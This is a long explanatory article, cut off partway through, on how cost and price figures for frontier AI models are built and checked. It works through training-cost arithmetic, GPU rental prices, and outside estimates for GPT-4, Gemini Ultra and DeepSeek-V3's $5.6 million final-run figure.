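# Cost and price claims for frontier AI models: how the figures are made and how to check them

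## What a cost or price figure for an AI model measures

A cost figure for an AI model is what its developer spent to make the model or spends to run it, or an outsider's estimate of that amount. A price figure is what customers pay to use the model. Developers, journalists and analysts publish both, and investors, legislators and rival developers act on them. Figures for the same model can differ a hundredfold, even when everyone reports honestly, because publishers count different things. Most training cost figures cover only part of the work of making a model. This is true of the best-known one, the $5.6 million that the Chinese developer DeepSeek gave for its V3 model.

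### The stages of making and serving a model

A language model consists largely of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Training runs on specialised chips called GPUs, most of them from Nvidia. Much of the cost depends on how many chips the developer uses and for how long.

Researchers first train many small models to find out which designs, data and settings are worth trying at full size. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, a newsletter article by a researcher who builds open models, describes thousands of runs on models of one to seven billion parameters as common practice. These runs cost chip time and salaries, and the public never sees the resulting models.

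The next stage is pretraining, in which the model processes trillions of tokens and learns to predict each one from those before it. Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes and produces, often a short word or part of one. Pretraining uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. It produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoner. One method is to train it on examples of good answers. In another, reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers to each question, a program or a second model grades them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Developers can also use distillation, which means training the model on a stronger model's outputs. Distillation is cheap for the developer, partly because somebody else has already paid to train the stronger model.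 Post-training also has its own experiments. For Tülu 3, a set of openly documented models, the team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on a recipe, according to Interconnects. Only one of them would count towards the final training run, which produced the released model.

Serving a model, also called inference, means running it to answer users' requests. Every request uses chips and electricity, so serving costs continue after training ends. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters, so other companies can also serve it and pay the cost of doing so.

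### From arithmetic to dollars

The basic formula for the cost of a training run has two terms:

cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

A GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour, so a thousand chips running for a day make 24,000 GPU-hours. If the developer publishes the GPU-hours, only the price remains to be settled. If it does not, an outsider can start from the amount of computation, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). For a model with N active parameters trained on D tokens,

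total FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training requires per active parameter for each token. Two come from the multiplication and addition involving each parameter as the token passes through the model, and about four come from working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. The rule ignores attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones, but this causes little error for short texts. The research group Epoch AI calculates that when Meta's Llama 3 70B generates text, attention takes as much arithmetic as the parameters only after about 50,000 tokens of preceding text. For DeepSeek-V3, the figure is about 5,000. Reinforcement learning needs a separate count because the model must first generate the answers it trains on.

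The word "active" matters because of a design called mixture of experts. In a conventional, "dense" model every parameter works on every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into blocks, the experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but in each such layer a token passes through one shared expert and 8 of 256 others, so only about 37 billion parameters are active at a time. Anyone who puts 671 billion into the formula overstates the computation 18 times. (The total still matters for memory, since the chips have to hold all the experts.)

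GPU-hours equal total FLOP divided by the number of operations a chip actually performs in an hour. That number is the chip's peak speed times its utilisation, the fraction of the peak it reaches in practice. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Mixture-of-experts models lose more time this way because their experts sit on different chips and tokens have to travel between them. Epoch AI puts utilisation in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining at around 23%.

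### One run, four totals

Suppose a model has 60 billion active parameters and is trained on 12 trillion tokens. The formula gives 4.32 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and reaches 40% of it. One chip then performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so the run needs 3 million GPU-hours, or 2,500 chips for 50 days. The developer owns 10,000 such chips and uses the remaining 7,500 for other work.

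At $2 per GPU-hour, the rental rate Epoch AI used in its own calculation, the run costs $6 million. Someone who already had the recipe and the data would pay this much to repeat it. The figure is hypothetical for the developer, which owns its chips and paid no rent.

Estimating the owner's cost requires amortisation, which charges the run a share of the hardware's purchase price in proportion to how much of the hardware's life it used. Interconnects gives a market price of $30,000 for one H100. If servers and networking add half as much again, and the equipment runs around the clock for four years, each GPU-hour costs $1.28 and the run costs $3.9 million. Electricity adds about $0.3 million, based on the newsletter's figure of $10 million a year for a cluster of 10,000 chips. The total of $4.2 million is below the rental figure because rent also has to cover the landlord's idle hours, buildings,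 staff, interest and profit. The total depends heavily on the assumed lifetime. If the chips are worthless after two years, the same run costs about $8 million.

All 10,000 chips, with their servers and networking, cost $450 million. This is capital expenditure, or money spent on acquiring assets. It shows how much a company must spend before it can work at this scale, but it overstates the cost of this model, which used less than 1% of the GPU-hours the cluster can deliver in four years.

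The fourth account covers the whole programme. Interconnects estimates that pretraining experiments for DeepSeek-V3 took two to four times the computation of the reported run. At three times, the experiments add $18 million at rental rates to the $6 million for the final run. A full-sized run that failed halfway adds $3 million, post-training and its discarded attempts add another $3 million, and a hundred people at $300,000 each for a year add $30 million. The total is $60 million.

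| Account | What goes in | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware | The run's share of the chips' life, plus electricity | $4.2 million |
| Rental price | 3 million GPU-hours at $2 | $6 million |
| Full programme | Final run, experiments, failed run, post-training, staff | $60 million |
| Purchase of the cluster | 10,000 chips with servers and networking | $450 million |

The largest total is 107 times the smallest, although all four are arithmetically correct. The programme figure is the least certain. Its factor of three is based on a practitioner's judgement, and some of the experiments will also benefit the next model, so it is debatable how much of their cost should be assigned to this one.

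Interconnects calls it "deceptive" to estimate a model's cost from the market rental price of the GPUs used in its final training run, but accepts the same figure as a measure of efficiency. That seems right, because the figure allows a fair comparison of two training runs but is a poor guide to what a newcomer would have to spend to build a comparable model.

### How rental prices have moved

The $2 rate in the example is an assumption, and many published claims rely on a similar one. Companies can rent chips on demand, by the hour, or sign a contract for months or years, usually at a lower rate. IntuitionLabs compared providers' published on-demand prices for an H100 in autumn 2026 and found a range from $1.99 to $12.29 an hour. The hypothetical run in the example would cost $6 million at the lowest rate and $37 million at the highest.

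H100 rental prices fell for several years. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, tracks them with a weighted average of market prices and surveyed contracts, described in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The largest cloud companies get the most weight. SemiAnalysis put the average at $6.62 in the second half of 2023, $3.91 at the end of 2024 and $2.79 in July 2025. One-year contracts were cheaper throughout. In early 2025, when Epoch AI made its calculation, they cost about $1.80 to $2.10, so $2 was a reasonable contract rate, though SemiAnalysis' average was $3.60.

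SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that prices for one-year H100 contracts then turned upward, rising almost 40% from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, while on-demand capacity sold out for every type of chip. The composite average barely moved in those months, so it did not show the shortage. By mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), renters were paying specialised cloud companies $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. The invented run would cost $8.2 million at the first rate and $10.6 million at the second.

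Older chips were still gaining value in November. On Nvidia's earnings call of 17 November, interim chief executive Colette Kress said that customers were renewing leases on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, at up to twice the original price (王 and 谭, 2026, *直击英伟达财报电话会，Token降价、旧芯片涨租*). Rents for the B300, from the newer Blackwell generation, had risen more than 60% since its launch.

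Within two weeks, prices were reported to be falling. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. The Chinese news service Cailianshe (财联社) relayed the details in *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), reporting that rates on some multi-year contracts for advanced chips had dropped 30 to 40% in a matter of weeks. It attributed the drop to a new American export-control order, which left more chips on the domestic market, and to more expensive financing and delays in building data centres. SpaceX, which rents out chips from its own data centres, cut its rate for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, adds that SpaceX was offering 50,000 older H200 chips, whose lease Anthropic had decided not to renew, at about $5, compared with a market rate of $6.53.

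It is too early to call this a general fall. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said on 28 November that deployments of up to roughly 5,000 GPUs were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026). Musk has an interest as a seller, but the distinction matters for training costs because large training runs need tightly connected clusters. The price measures are also hard to reconcile. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but calculates no faster, yet the market rate Parekh gives for it is more than double October's transaction price for the H100. A claim that gives a dollar total without the chip, the date and the type of contract leaves much open to interpretation.

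### Price and cost in serving

Developers sell access to their models by the token. The list price is the published price per million tokens, before discounts, and it usually has separate rates for input, output and cached input. Input tokens, the text a customer sends, cost less than output tokens because the system can process many of them at once. The model generates output tokens one after another, each with a new pass through the active parameters. Cached input is text the system has already processed, such as a long document that a user asks several questions about. Developers charge less for it because the system has stored the intermediate results and can skip most of the work.

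If a model's list prices per million tokens are $1 for input, $0.10 for cached input and $3 for output, a request with 20,000 new input tokens, 80,000 cached ones and 5,000 output tokens costs the customer 4.3 cents. If a second model with the same list prices writes 20,000 output tokens to solve the same problem because it reasons at greater length, the customer pays 8.8 cents. These totals are the cost per task, and comparing list prices alone will miss the difference between them.

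None of these prices is the developer's cost, which depends partly on how busy its servers are. Suppose the developer rents an eight-chip server for $16 an hour, and the server can generate 5,000 output tokens per second across all users. At full capacity, it produces 18 million tokens an hour at a cost of 89 cents per million. With a quarter of that traffic, the rent stays the same and the cost rises to $3.56 per million. Ignoring input tokens, a price of $3 per million output tokens gives a gross margin (revenue minus the cost of revenue, as a share of revenue) of 70% in the first case and minus 19% in the second. Cost of revenue is the accounting line for the cost of delivering the product, and companies have some freedom in deciding what to include in it.

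So a low price can mean an efficient model, busy servers, or a seller willing to accept a thin margin or a loss. Prices also don't simply follow the cost of chips. Kress said on the same November call that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May, while chip rents, by her account, had been rising. Either each GPU-hour was producing far more tokens or sellers were keeping less of the revenue, and readers can't tell which from price data alone.

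### Grades of evidence

Cost claims also differ in how well anyone can check them. The grades below, from strongest to weakest, rate how reliable a number is, not how relevant it is. Even a fully reliable figure for a company's capital expenditure is poor evidence of what one of its models cost.

Audited accounts are the most reliable source, because an outside accountant has examined them and the company faces legal consequences if they mislead investors. However, they cover a whole company over a year and rarely give separate figures for a single model.

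The next group is figures that an outsider can recompute because the developer has published the parameters, tokens, chip type and GPU-hours. If the developer of the invented model claimed 300,000 GPU-hours instead of 3 million, anyone could calculate that its chips would have had to run at four times their peak speed. An outsider can detect an impossible claim about the reported run this way, but can't detect other runs that the developer left out.

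A developer's own statement without such inputs ranks lower. The developer knows the true figure, but it chooses what to count and may want to look frugal to customers or well equipped to job candidates.

Outside estimates depend on assumptions about facts the developer has not disclosed. The factor of two to four for experiments is one such assumption. A good estimate states its assumptions, so that a reader who doubts the rental rate or the utilisation can substitute another value and see how much the total changes.

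Leaks and anonymous reports are the weakest grade of evidence, though they are sometimes the only evidence available for a private company. For example, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) relies on people familiar with the company's finances. Such a report may well be accurate, but readers cannot inspect the documents behind it and often cannot tell which costs the figure includes.

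## GPT-4: three outside estimates of one training run

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size, training computation or cost. Public information about the cost comes from a remark by the company's chief executive, a leak, and calculations by outsiders. The best-known outside estimates are $40 million, $78 million and $800 million, though all three are for much the same chips running for about three months.

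### The remark and the leak

At an MIT event in April 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was asked whether training GPT-4 had cost $100 million. "It's more than that," he replied, as quoted by Lyons (2025) in *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3*. He did not elaborate, according to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*.

The remark is hard to use because nobody outside OpenAI knows what Altman was counting. The final training run alone could have cost that much. Lyons calculates that 30,000 GPUs at $3 an hour each for 50 days would cost $108 million. Altman may also have included experiments, failed runs, data and salaries. Lyons adds that the head of a venture-funded company has reasons to quote the largest plausible figure, since a high cost discourages competitors and helps justify raising more money.

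Three months later, Patel and Wong (2023) published leaked details of how OpenAI had built and trained the model. Their article, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, was for paying subscribers of SemiAnalysis and did not name its sources. According to a summary by LongPort (2023), OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia generation before the H100, for 90 to 100 days at 32 to 36% utilisation, and performed about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

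These numbers fit together. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 25,000 of them at 34% utilisation would need 94 days. This is weak confirmation, because whoever compiled the numbers may have calculated one from the others. The leaked cost fits less well. The summary gives $63 million at $1 per GPU-hour, which implies 63 million GPU-hours, but 25,000 chips running for 90 to 100 days provide only 54 to 60 million. In a later article, SemiAnalysis itself put the number of chips at about 20,000, with the same computation and duration. That would cut the GPU-hours by a fifth and require a utilisation of 40 to 44%.

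Epoch AI's database, published as *Compute-intensive models*, also lists 25,000 A100s for GPT-4. Its entry cites SemiAnalysis for the amount of training text, adds that OpenAI has not verified that number, and labels the whole estimate "speculative". The dollar figures that follow probably all depend on one leak, so they can't be used to check one another's chip counts.

### From chips to an amortised cost

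*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford, gives the most detailed public method. It estimates that the hardware and electricity for GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million. Readers can approximately reproduce this figure from the paper's formulas and inputs, starting with 25,000 chips running for 95 days, or 57 million GPU-hours.

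The first step is the purchase price. A single A100 cost $15,000 in 2020. Cottier and colleagues multiply this by 1.66 to cover the rest of the server, a factor they get by comparing the price of a complete eight-chip server with that of eight separate chips. They multiply again by 1.23 to cover the network that connects the servers. Each installed chip costs about $30,600, and 25,000 of them cost $766 million. The published estimate for the hardware is $800 million.

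Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses 28% of its remaining value each year, because new chips have offered more computation per dollar at about that rate. The example in the previous section instead spread the purchase price evenly over a fixed lifetime. They also assume that buyers received their chips in August 2020, 90 days after the A100 went on the market. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so the run would have begun around May of that year, when the chips were 21 months old and worth 57% of their purchase price, or $17,400 each.

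The run is then charged for the value the chips lost while it lasted:

amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (GPU-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Dividing the GPU-hours by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, gives about 6,500 chip-years. The 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss in value at the start of the run. It is higher than 28% because the value it applies to shrinks during the year. The result is about $36 million.

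The last cost to add is electricity. An eight-chip A100 server is rated at 6.5 kilowatts. Cottier and colleagues assume that GPUs draw 75% of their rated power on average, and that a large company's data centre needs another 10% for cooling and power distribution. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a typical American industrial price, the electricity for the run cost about $3 million. This brings the total to a little over $39 million, which agrees with the published $40 million.

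The method leaves out some costs of ownership, including the data centre building, its staff, and interest on the money used to buy the hardware. OpenAI trained in Microsoft's data centres, so $40 million is closer to what the run cost Microsoft than to what OpenAI paid.

### The rental estimate

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* (2024), an annual survey of the field, estimated that OpenAI used $78 million worth of compute to train GPT-4. The estimate multiplies the GPU-hours by a historical cloud price. Cottier and colleagues, who supplied the estimates, looked for the cloud provider the developer had most likely used and took its listed price nearest to the likely date. For OpenAI, that provider was Microsoft. By default they used the rate for a three-year commitment, because quotes they had requested showed that large customers pay much less than the public hourly price. Spread over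 57 million GPU-hours, $78 million comes to $1.37 per GPU-hour.

Across all the models in the study, rental prices gave totals about twice as high as those from the amortised method. Cottier and colleagues prefer the amortised figures for frontier models because the developers usually own their chips or have private agreements.

I expect the true cost to be higher than the amortised figures, because they were too low in the study's only two tests. For BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, the project's grant and the share of its energy that went into the final run imply a cost of $1.2 million. The amortised estimate was $0.8 to 0.9 million and the rental estimate $2 million. For OPT-175B, which Meta built to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3, Meta's training log implies $1.98 million, against an amortised estimate of $0.7 million and a rental estimate of $1.5 million. Two tests on models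 much smaller than GPT-4 are weak evidence, though.

### How a false gap arises

The purchase figure of $800 million is capital expenditure, and it is 20 times the amortised figure and ten times the rental figure. If a second company had done an identical run, renting the same number of A100s for the same 95 days, and reported $78 million, a journalist who compared that with OpenAI's $800 million would wrongly conclude that the second company was ten times as efficient.

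The same thing can happen with real models. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023. It had trained the model on TPUs, chips that Google designs for its own use.

| Method | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy (Cottier and colleagues) | $40 million | $30 million |
| Cloud rental (Stanford HAI) | $78 million | $191 million |
| Hardware purchase | $800 million | about $600 million |

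The last figure for Gemini Ultra comes from applying Cottier and colleagues' formula to the 57,000 TPUs that Epoch AI guesses Google used. At rental prices, Gemini Ultra cost 2.4 times as much as GPT-4. Comparing GPT-4's purchase figure with Gemini Ultra's rental figure instead makes GPT-4 look four times as expensive as Gemini Ultra.

Using one method for both models removes the false gap, but which model cost more still depends on the method. The amortised figures put GPT-4's cost slightly higher because of the price assigned to Google's TPUs. Google does not sell these chips, so Cottier and colleagues estimated what one costs Google. For the version used to train Gemini Ultra, they estimated about $2,200 from manufacturing costs and about $12,100 from the price of a comparable GPU, then took the geometric mean, roughly $5,200. Google's cloud customers pay a rental price that also covers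 its profit, so training Gemini Ultra would have cost them more than it cost Google.

### Staff and experiments

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of the whole project for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. They assumed that a project's total computation, including experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning, was between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. To estimate staff costs, they started from the published lists of contributors, which had 284 people for GPT-4. They assumed that the median contributor spent a fifth of their time on the model and that the median full-time employee cost $330,000 a year, including shares.

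| Part of the project's cost | Share across the four models |
|---|---|
| Research staff, including shares | 29–49% |
| AI chips, servers and networking together | 47–64% |
| of which server parts other than AI chips | 15–22% |
| of which networking between servers | 9–13% |
| Electricity | 2–6% |

The AI chips make up the rest of the hardware cost, roughly a quarter of the project's total or somewhat more. If company shares are excluded from pay, staff costs fall to between 19 and 33%. Gemini Ultra has the highest percentage for staff, partly because it lists 941 contributors, many of whom may have done very little.

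The hardware cost of the whole GPT-4 project was $90 million. If hardware made up 47 to 64% of the total, the project cost between $140 million and $190 million. That range is compatible with Altman's "more than" $100 million, but it doesn't show that he meant the whole project.

The multiplier of 2.2 may be too low for more recent work. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it went to the final training runs of released models. The comparison is loose because the $5 billion also covered basic research and models that OpenAI had not yet released.

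### What OpenAI's silence leaves open

Cottier and colleagues give 90% ranges for their estimates. For models trained on GPUs, the amortised cost could be 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, which for GPT-4 means $12 million to $160 million. The rental figure falls well inside that range. The range for the purchase cost is narrower, within a factor of two either way. For models trained on TPUs, the amortised cost could be 0.2 to 5 times the estimate, so Gemini Ultra could have cost Google between $6 million and $150 million.

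Most of this uncertainty comes from the price of a chip, which could be wrong by a factor of two for GPUs and four for TPUs, and the number of chip-hours, which could be wrong by a factor of three. The depreciation rate matters much less. Varying it within its 90% range changed the estimates by only 10 to 15% on average, because faster depreciation lowers the value of the chips at the start of a run but increases the share of that value lost during it.

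Better modelling cannot narrow the range much, because the missing facts are in OpenAI's records and its contract with Microsoft. If OpenAI disclosed the GPU-hours, that would remove one of the two main unknowns. Without that figure, researchers can estimate a model's training computation from its performance. Epoch AI does this for several models by comparing their benchmark scores with those of models whose training computation is known. When it tested the method on known models, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It does not use the method for reasoning models, which gain part of their performance from extra computation while answering.

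For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, such unknowns produce a wide range of cost estimates. Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, among other evidence, to estimate that OpenAI had trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Multiplying the three low values gives $130 million, and the three high values give $1.2 billion. All three are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but OpenAI has published nothing that rules out a difference of several hundred million dollars between estimates.

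### The trend since GPT-4

Growth rates are more reliable than the individual figures, since an error that affects every model equally does not change the rate. Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models released up to the end of 2023, each among the ten that had used the most computation when it was released. The amortised cost of the final run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. Costs calculated from rental prices had grown 2.5-fold a year. Extending the trend from GPT-4's $40 million, they projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

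Those results date from 2024, and the estimates have risen faster since. Epoch AI's cost table lists Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, at $50 million and xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at $500 million. Growth of 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million would have given about $300 million by then. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year. This fits the same page's figures for training computation, which has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and for the performance of AI chips per dollar, which has improved by 49% a year since 2023. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, growth of 2.4-fold a year gives $1.1 billion at the start of 2027, while growth of 3.5-fold gives $4.7 billion.

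The estimate for Grok 4 has the same weakness as those for GPT-4. Epoch AI multiplied 246 million H100-hours by a rental price of about $2 and got $490 million, then calculated depreciation and electricity separately and got $490 million again. The agreement supports the price per hour, but both calculations use the same number of hours. Epoch AI inferred that number from xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI calls "often vague".

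Grok 4 is also the newest model in the cost table, and Epoch AI lists it as the largest known training run. At either growth rate, the largest run would have reached a billion dollars in the first half of 2026, but there is no cost estimate for a 2026 model to test this. The trend describes only the largest runs. Lyons quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model from June 2024, cost "a few $10M's to train". Amodei declined to give an exact number.

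## DeepSeek-V3 and its $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024. The company grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI for trading and funded DeepSeek's work. OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4, but DeepSeek published V3's size, amount of training text, chip type and GPU-hours, so outsiders can recompute the cost of the training run. A month later, headlines presented roughly $6 million as the cost of a leading AI model. The calculation behind that figure is sound, but it covers only the final training run, as DeepSeek itself pointed out.

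### How DeepSeek calculated it

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists GPU-hours for three stages of training and multiplies them by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The GPUs were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between GPUs to satisfy American export rules.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
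| Further training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The rent is hypothetical, because DeepSeek describes the 2,048 H800s as its own cluster. The earlier worked example used a price of $45,000 per chip, including its share of servers and networking. At that price, a cluster of this size would cost about $92 million to buy.

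DeepSeek wrote that the total covered "only the official training" and excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one component of a model to see how much it contributes. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek staff, describes one set of such experiments, in which the company tested 8-bit arithmetic on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before using it in V3. Interconnects guesses that all the pretraining experiments took two to four times the reported computation, which would add $11 million to $22 million.

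Even the pretraining figure may be slightly low. DeepSeek gives a rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens comes to exactly the 2,664,000 GPU-hours it reports. The company seems to have multiplied a rounded rate by the number of tokens instead of adding up the hours the run occupied the cluster. A total calculated this way leaves out time lost to breakdowns. Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs while training Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,000 chips, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). DeepSeek used about an eighth as many chips and probably had fewer failures. If it lost 10% of its time, the cost would rise by only about $0.5 million.

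The $10,000 for post-training looks very low. One reason is that DeepSeek used an early version of its R1 reasoning model to produce some of V3's training data, according to Interconnects, and the table doesn't include the cost of making that version. Developers have since begun to spend much more on this stage. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that has 23.4 billion active parameters and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which implies almost the same pretraining computation as V3's. Its developer, Reflection, then ran reinforcement learning on 10,500 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips over four weeks. If all the chips ran throughout, that is about 7 million GPU-hours, or 1,400 times the 5,000 in DeepSeek's post-training figure.

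### Whether the GPU-hours are plausible

The formula for training computation gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

To perform this many operations in 2.664 million GPU-hours, each chip had to average about 343 trillion per second. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100, which Nvidia lists at a peak of 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The peak is about twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek used for much of the work. So DeepSeek's chips needed to average 35% of their 16-bit peak, or 17% of their 8-bit peak. At the full 8-bit speed, the run would have taken 461,000 GPU-hours, and DeepSeek reported almost six times as many.

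Epoch AI's 23% utilisation figure, given earlier, is also relative to the 8-bit peak, but for a slower version of the H800. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek uses the faster SXM version, so 17% is the better figure.

Zhao and colleagues also report that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days and 2.67 million GPU-hours. They put the speed of each chip at 385 trillion operations per second, which is 12% more than the formula implies because they include attention, which the formula leaves out. This raises the count from 222 billion to 250 billion operations per token. DeepSeek's numbers are therefore consistent with one another, but this is limited reassurance because all of them come from DeepSeek.

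DeepSeek's claimed speed is ordinary compared with other reported figures. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 30.8 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which also comes to 343 trillion operations per second per chip. While the run was going smoothly, Meta's chips reached 380 to 430 trillion, or 38 to 43% of their 16-bit peak. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a much smaller project, reached 558 trillion, or 56%, on 128 H100s, though small clusters usually lose less time to communication.

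Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, used general formulas to estimate that training V3 took 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, and called the agreement with DeepSeek's figures "remarkably good". The agreement is partly luck, because two of his choices largely offset each other. He counts a multiplication and its accompanying addition as one operation, which halves the total. He also assumes that DeepSeek trained mostly on texts of 32,000 tokens, but DeepSeek used texts of about 4,000 tokens for pretraining. Attention takes more work on long texts, so this assumption raises the total by about three quarters.

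Some of the scepticism about V3 arose because it outperformed models trained with more computation. Llama 3 70B, for instance, used about twice as much and scores clearly lower on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributes V3's advantage to improvements in model design and possibly in data, and finds no evidence that DeepSeek understated its costs. If anything, it considers the reported GPU-hours high for a model of this kind.

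None of these checks can confirm how much text DeepSeek used. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei accepts the $6 million figure but points out that outsiders can verify the model's size but not the number of training tokens. If DeepSeek had trained on 30 trillion tokens and reported only half the tokens and half the GPU-hours, the calculated speed per chip would be the same.

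### Where the saving came from

Training Llama 3.1 405B took 11.6 times as many GPU-hours and 11.6 times as much computation as pretraining V3. DeepSeek's chips therefore did about as much computation per hour as Meta's, and V3 was cheaper because it needed less computation.

Most of the reduction comes from the mixture-of-experts design. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model with 11 times as many active parameters as V3. Zhao and colleagues put the training computation per token, including attention, at 2,448 billion operations for the Llama model and 250 billion for V3. Alibaba's Qwen, a dense model with 72 billion parameters, needs 394 billion.

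The drawback is that tokens have to travel between experts. Epoch AI estimated that if DeepSeek had sent everything over the network between servers, without trying to reduce the traffic, delivering each token's data to its experts would have taken more than 11 days. With the other transfers that training requires, communication alone could have exceeded the 55 days of the run.

DeepSeek limited the traffic by placing the experts in eight groups, each on its own server, and sending each token to at most four of them. The system sends a token to each of these servers only once, then passes it to the right chips over the faster links inside the server. These links are slower in an H800 server than in an H100 server, at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900, but about four times as fast as the network between servers. DeepSeek also scheduled the work so that chips could process one batch of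 data while another was in transit.

The 8-bit numbers DeepSeek used take half the memory of 16-bit numbers, and the chip can multiply them up to twice as fast. But they are less precise, and small errors can build up over a long run. DeepSeek reduced the errors by dividing the numbers into small blocks, each with its own scale, and by adding up results at higher precision. In the company's tests on smaller models, the relative loss of accuracy stayed below 0.25%. The speedup was less than twofold because DeepSeek kept part of the calculation at higher precision.

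It is hard to say how much each of these measures contributed. Meta trained a dense model in 16-bit arithmetic and got the same average speed per chip, so 8-bit arithmetic and careful communication plausibly made up for the speed that the mixture of experts would otherwise have lost. Sources also disagree about how new the methods were. Zhao and colleagues know of no earlier large open model trained in 8-bit arithmetic, while SemiAnalysis reported that leading American developers had been using it for some time.

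### The same run at other rents

The next table applies DeepSeek's $2, a reasonable contract rate at the time, and four other rates to both models. All but the first two are H100 prices, because there is no comparable series for H800s in China.

| Rate per GPU-hour | Basis | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.14 | Press's assumption of $10,000 per chip per year | $3.2 million | $35 million |
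| $2.00 | DeepSeek's assumption | $5.6 million | $62 million |
| $2.74 | Paid to specialised cloud companies, October 2026 | $7.6 million | $84 million |
| $3.91 | SemiAnalysis' average, end of 2024 | $10.9 million | $120 million |
| $12.29 | Highest advertised price, autumn 2026 | $34 million | $379 million |

The dollar totals vary more than tenfold, but V3 costs one eleventh as much as the Llama model in every row. Data Phoenix's *The massive DeepSeek V3 rivals many of the latest openly available models* correctly applied DeepSeek's rate of $2 per GPU-hour to Meta's GPU-hours as well. Pricing V3 at $2 and the Llama model at $3.91 would make the gap look about twice as large.

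### The figure in the press and the fall in Nvidia's shares

On the day DeepSeek released V3, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy posted that the company had trained it on "a joke of a budget (2048 GPUs for 2 months, $6M)", and his numbers were right for the final run. Maginative's *DeepSeek V3 Achieves Frontier AI Performance at a Fraction of the Cost* reproduced the post.

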